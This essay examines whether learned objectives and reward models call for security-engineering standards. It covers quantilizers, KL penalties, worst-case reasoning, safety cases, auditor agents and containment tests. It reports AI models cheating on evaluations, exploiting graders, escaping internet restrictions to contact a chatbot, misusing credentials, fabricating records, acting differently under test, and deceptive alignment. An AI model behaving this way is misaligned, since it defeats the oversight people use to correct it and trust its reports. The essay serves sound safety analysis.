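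The cap also depends on flaws being rare under the base policy. If flaws make up more than 1% of its outputs and outscore everything else, a 1% quantilizer will choose a flaw every time. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted base distribution would come from, and human behaviour is only a partial answer. Suppose half of people's ordinary actions have hidden effects worth 1,000 and the other half have hidden effects worth −1,000. The average is zero, but a 50% quantilizer might select only the harmful half. The expected harm would only double, from 500 to 1,000, so the quantilizer's guarantee would still hold, but the benefits that used to offset the harm would be gone. According to *when to use quantilization*, if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the base policy gives any guarantee.

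In practice, the base policy is usually a model trained to predict text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a KL limit becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when the base policy predicts what a trusted person would do. A predictor in an unfamiliar situation should be uncertain, so it will give some probability to actions that the person would never take. If it gives such an action a 1% chance, an agent can take that action every time with a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this claim and report suggestive evidence from a fine-tuned language model, although they consider present systems too weak to show the full failure. They propose a stricter principle, "Don't do anything I mightn't do."

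Competition gives developers a reason to loosen whatever limit they choose. With normally distributed scores, moving from a 1% to a 0.1% quantilizer raises the average score from 2.67 to 3.37 and multiplies the bound on hidden harm by ten. Every test that uses the measure shows the higher score, but the extra risk may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. The gain from each tenfold loosening shrinks when scores are normally distributed, from 0.91 for the step from 10% to 1% to 0.70 for the step from 1% to 0.1%, but it may not shrink when scores are heavy-tailed.

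It is hard to say how much protection these penalties give in current training. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty towards a predictive base policy. We can't tell from this how strong the penalties were, and no published figures appear to settle the question for the leading models of 2026. Even a published penalty weight would mean little without the range of scores and the length of the tasks. Whatever limits OpenAI used on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR still caught the model cheating often. A stronger penalty might have prevented this, but only if the policy it kept the model close to rarely cheated.

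## Does the argument justify treating a learned objective as a security problem?

The argument about anticipating optimizers gives developers a reason to treat a learned objective as a security problem, but only where something selects for the objective's flaws. In that case, they have reason to ask what security engineers ask about a product, which is whether someone who wants it to fail can make it fail. If nothing selects for the flaws, it still matters how common they are, just as most engineers want to know how often a product fails.

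### What security engineers have to show

A security engineer first states who might attack a system, what the attackers want and what they can do, then assumes that they know the design. Cryptographers call this assumption Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. The design succeeds only if it withstands every attack that the attackers could carry out.

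In *AI safety mindset* on Arbital, Yudkowsky compares this requirement with building a bridge. A bridge engineer has to find one design d that stands. A cryptographer has to find a design that withstands every attack a in the set A of attacks that opponents could think of:

$$\text{bridge: } \exists d\ \ \text{Stands}(d) \qquad\qquad \text{cipher: } \exists d\ \forall a \in A\ \ \text{Withstands}(d, a)$$

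A cipher is harder to design than a bridge, and it is harder to tell whether the design works. Years of heavy traffic are good evidence that a bridge is well designed, but a cipher that has survived a thousand attacks may still be broken by the next one.

Random tests reveal even less about attacks. Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. Of the about 10^2400 possible inputs, 10^100 make the program misbehave. A computer that tried a billion random inputs every second would not find one of these before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understood the program might.

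The dialogue also distinguishes ordinary paranoia, which means blocking the attacks one can imagine, from a deeper habit of removing the assumptions that security depends on. An ordinarily paranoid programmer might encrypt a file of passwords and hide the key elsewhere on the disk. But an attacker who can read the whole disk gets both the file and the key. Hiding seven keys would add little, because the same attack would probably reveal all of them. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can use to check a password but can't easily reverse. The system then no longer depends on keeping the file secret. Yudkowsky would still protect the file, in case someone finds a way to break the hash.

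Extra complexity can make a system weaker. Arbital's example is the Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. Its designers added a part that sent each letter back through the wheels for another three substitutions. As a side effect, the machine never encoded a letter as itself, which greatly helped codebreakers.

Yudkowsky applies the same habit to AI. Suppose developers leave a system running overnight and worry that it could improve itself dangerously fast. He thinks they should avoid depending on an estimate of how fast it might improve. The system could instead measure its own improvement and suspend itself at a set limit until a programmer approves the progress. If this mechanism works, the developers are safe however fast the system improves.

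In the terms of Pace's *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a safeguard that prevents only common failures makes a system more useful but not more secure.

### Existence and frequency

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, points out in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) that people assume the worst for several reasons and often confuse them. He confused two of them himself until shortly before he wrote the post.

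One reason to treat a learned objective as a security problem is that something is optimizing against you. Shlegeris imagines ten clever people checking an unaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden traps. The AI will probably find a harmful action that all ten miss, however rare such actions are.

Another reason is that most of the possible outcomes are bad, even though there is no adversary. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that training has more paths to a deceptively aligned model, which behaves well in training to further other aims, than to a robustly aligned one. This is a claim about proportions, so if half of the models that training might produce were aligned, developers would have a 50% chance of getting an aligned one.

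These two reasons call for different work. Suppose one in 1,000 models that training might produce would pass all the developers' tests and later do serious harm. A change that removes 90% of these models lowers the risk of producing one from 0.1% to 0.01%. Now suppose a harmful model already exists and can get past its monitor in ten ways. Blocking nine of them may hardly lower the risk, because the model can still use the tenth.

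People can also assume the worst without expecting it to happen. Cryptographers design for an eavesdropper who reads every message, although most messages have no eavesdropper. A method that works under this assumption also works in easier conditions. Other researchers focus on unlikely disasters because they expect their work to make the most difference there. Shlegeris adds that unlikely failures can be worth preventing when there are many of them. He suggests there may be 100 scenarios about as plausible as a terrorist joining the people who label training data. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 39%.

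When a critic calls a failure far-fetched, whether this is a good objection depends on why someone treats the learned objective as a security problem. If an optimizer is looking for the failure, its strangeness is no reason to dismiss it, and the critic has to show that the failure can't occur, that the optimizer could never find it, or that nothing is selecting for it. If the claim is only about proportions, the critic may be right, and the two sides should discuss what the proportions are. Someone who assumes the worst in order to find a general solution can agree that the scenario is unlikely and keep working.

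### A reward model, an evaluator and a training run

A reward model is under selection pressure throughout training. While the policy searches without modelling its grader, the rarity of the reward model's flaws gives some protection. But a policy that learns to model its grader, as o3 seems to have done during a single training run, may construct outputs that random sampling would almost never produce. A reward model can therefore lose the protection of rarity partway through a run.

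The security standard fits best when a trained agent has an objective its evaluator would reject. Such an agent can study the evaluator, wait for a good opportunity and exploit a single flaw. An agent without such an objective will get past the evaluator only by accident, so the evaluator's average error rate is a fair guide to the risk. Developers often can't tell which kind of agent they have, because the two may behave identically in every test. An error rate measured on harmless agents is therefore weak evidence of what would happen with the other kind.

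Shlegeris argues that the training algorithm isn't trying to harm anyone, so the mere possibility of a dangerous model isn't decisive. Developers should ask how likely training is to produce one. Security-style reasoning would exaggerate the danger here, because a dangerous model can't do anything if training never produces it.

Developers can raise this likelihood themselves by the way they select models. Suppose 90% of training runs produce models that fail the developers' tests, 9% produce good models that pass, and 1% produce deceptive models that also pass. Developers who repeat training until a model passes will end up with a deceptive one 10% of the time. Selecting on the tests makes deceptive models ten times as common among the models developers keep as among all those they train, even though no attacker is involved.

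Models can also act long before their training ends. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz describes a case in which OpenAI paused training of its most capable models because an agent had slipped through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. However likely or unlikely training is to produce such an agent, the restrictions have to hold once it exists, and whether they have a gap then matters more than how rare the gap is.

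### Is machine learning too unlike computer security?

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, rejects the comparison with computer security in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), because security engineers face intelligent people who search for any weakness, while someone who trains a neural network usually doesn't. He also thinks machine learning is different enough from other fields that their lessons may not carry over. For example, a small change can ruin a cipher, but neural networks often tolerate substantial changes to their size, data or even the order of their layers.

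The dialogue on ordinary paranoia answers the point about attackers. Its security professional says that what matters "isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." A process that selects for unusual states will reach states the designers never imagined, whether or not it is hostile. On this view, developers should use security-style reasoning when a system responds to the checks placed on it, as a model does when it recognizes a test and changes its behaviour.

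Such responses don't necessarily make the model look better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that reason a lot about how people are testing them. The researchers expected models to behave better when they knew someone was testing them, but these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests had some value. But the gap seemed to depend partly on what a model thought the test was for, a complication that doesn't arise when testing bridges.

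Pope's objection is more persuasive about methods than about the standard. Cryptographers can often give a mathematical reason to think an attack is hard. The security of RSA, a widely used cipher, depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of very large numbers. Nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't do this quickly, but mathematicians have good reasons to doubt that they can. Nobody knows of a comparable problem that an optimizer would have to solve to exploit a reward model. Developers may therefore need to meet a security standard without the tools cryptographers use to meet it.

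Another objection is that "secure" means nothing until someone says what the attacker can do. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this complaint about research on adversarial examples in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Many papers assumed that an attacker could make only tiny changes to an image, but few real attackers face that limit. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Attackers who can submit any image don't even need to alter one, because they can try ordinary images until the system makes a mistake. With an error rate of 1%, they would have a 95% chance of success within 300 independent attempts. Gilmer and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and possible actions.

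A learned objective must meet the same standard. If A includes every possible input, probably no learned measure will meet it. If A includes only what a particular optimizer can find and produce, a learned measure may meet it, but the result then depends on whether the limits of A were drawn correctly. The designers of the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, for example, had assumed that each agent would stay isolated.

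Gilmer and colleagues want assumptions about the attacker stated, and Yudkowsky wants as few assumptions as possible. These demands are compatible, since developers can remove an assumption more easily once they have written it down. If developers state in a safety argument that an agent can't query its evaluator, for example, someone can check whether the argument would still hold if the agent could.

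### Building no adversary

Yudkowsky doesn't recommend building an adversary and then defending against it. In *AI safety mindset* he writes that the AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right, though he calls this "a large 'if'". In the dialogue on ordinary paranoia, he argues that developers should never run "a search that will hurt you if the search comes up non-empty." If a system would harm its operators once it became capable enough, they should build a different system instead of trying to block everything the search might find. Turner's advice to avoid grader-optimizers has the same aim, as does Shah's suggestion that developers detect adversarial optimizers before they arise.

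If this succeeds, the developers no longer have to outwit a system that may be cleverer than they are. But checking the design still requires worst-case analysis. To find out whether a proposed objective would create an adversary, designers have to ask how a very capable optimizer could score highly in ways they didn't intend.

Developers also have to test the finished system, and an adversary may recognize the test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training has produced an adversary, and that a good system always passes the test. If the test catches 95% of adversaries, a pass lowers the probability of an adversary from 10% to about 0.6%. If adversaries recognize the test and it catches only 20% of them, the probability falls only to about 8%. Developers who assumed the higher detection rate would then underestimate the probability of an adversary by a factor of about 15.

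A second line of defence limits the harm if the developers are wrong. The total risk is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{adversary}) \times P(\text{defences fail} \mid \text{adversary}) + P(\text{no adversary}) \times P(\text{accident} \mid \text{no adversary})$$

Shlegeris's distinction applies here. The probability that training produces an adversary depends on how common such models are, while the probability that the defences fail against one depends on whether it can find a way past them. If both probabilities are 20% and accidents are negligible, the risk is 4%, and halving either probability halves the risk.

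These two probabilities aren't independent in practice. An adversary that passes every test is probably better than most at getting past safeguards, so developers can't judge their defences by the adversaries they have caught. Weak defences may also share a weakness. Yudkowsky compares a series of them to twenty amateur ciphers applied one after another, which an intern at the US National Security Agency could crack in an afternoon. He recommends one defence that should work by itself, with others as backup.

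### What developers ask to be shown

AI developers have begun to write safety cases, as other safety-critical industries already do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This standard is weaker than the cryptographer's because it allows some risk. When Anthropic sketched safety cases for AI in 2024, it considered a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible. It asked instead for a clear argument that others could check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

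OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies the idea to training. OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

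According to Mowshowitz's outline, OpenAI's training guidelines ask for worst-case stress tests, a list of the remaining risks, and dissenting arguments about how a training run might go wrong. Several senior managers review the case, and each can veto the run, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The dissents and vetoes make it more likely that someone will attack the argument before the developers rely on it, but the guidelines don't require proof that every attack fails. They also don't cover how models are used after training, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and then to public release.

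OpenAI concedes that it can't test a model in every situation, and it combines several kinds of evidence. These answer different questions:

| Evidence | What it helps to establish | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests of known failures | How often the model fails in those situations | The model may recognize the test |
| Observation of training and real use | How often it fails in practice | Rare failures take a long time to appear, and monitors miss some |
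| Auditor agents that search for failures | Whether a determined search can make it fail | A stronger search might succeed where this one didn't |

Only the auditor agents test whether a flaw exists, as security engineers do. They change the task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have found models that used other people's credentials or invented replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI plans to make such audits a core source of evidence for its safety cases. An audit can prove that a failure exists, but how much reassurance it gives when it finds none depends on how capable the auditor is.

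OpenAI comes closer to the security standard when it tests containment. It has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, break through security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. This meets much of Gilmer and colleagues' demand, because it specifies the attackers and their goals. OpenAI also says that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on security and isolation. In Yudkowsky's terms, the developers haven't yet shown that they are not building an adversary, and the second line of defence, security and isolation, is providing much of the protection that the first, alignment, should provide.

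Outside assessors are also starting to test these arguments. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations in November 2026. Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months to assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not elicit subversion.
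- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- People would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The last claim supports the two before it. Finding no subversion in tests and internal use is reassuring only if people would have noticed any that occurred. The claim about incentives comes closest to the goal of not building an adversary, but it is hard to establish because training can reward a habit that nobody intended to reward.

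Developers and assessors don't yet have a common standard for when such evidence is sufficient. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI has called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a large improvement if the company followed them fully, but he doubts they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries, among other things, that a list of risks covers only those somebody thought of, which is the weakness of ordinary paranoia.

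He would also count any attempt at misconduct as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it or the model abandoned it for strategic reasons. Security engineers already treat some harmless failures this way. The developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, treat every bug that causes a crash as a security flaw, because a crash shows that the program can reach states its designers meant to exclude. A blocked attempt is likewise evidence that the model was trying to get past its safeguards, and it may succeed next time.
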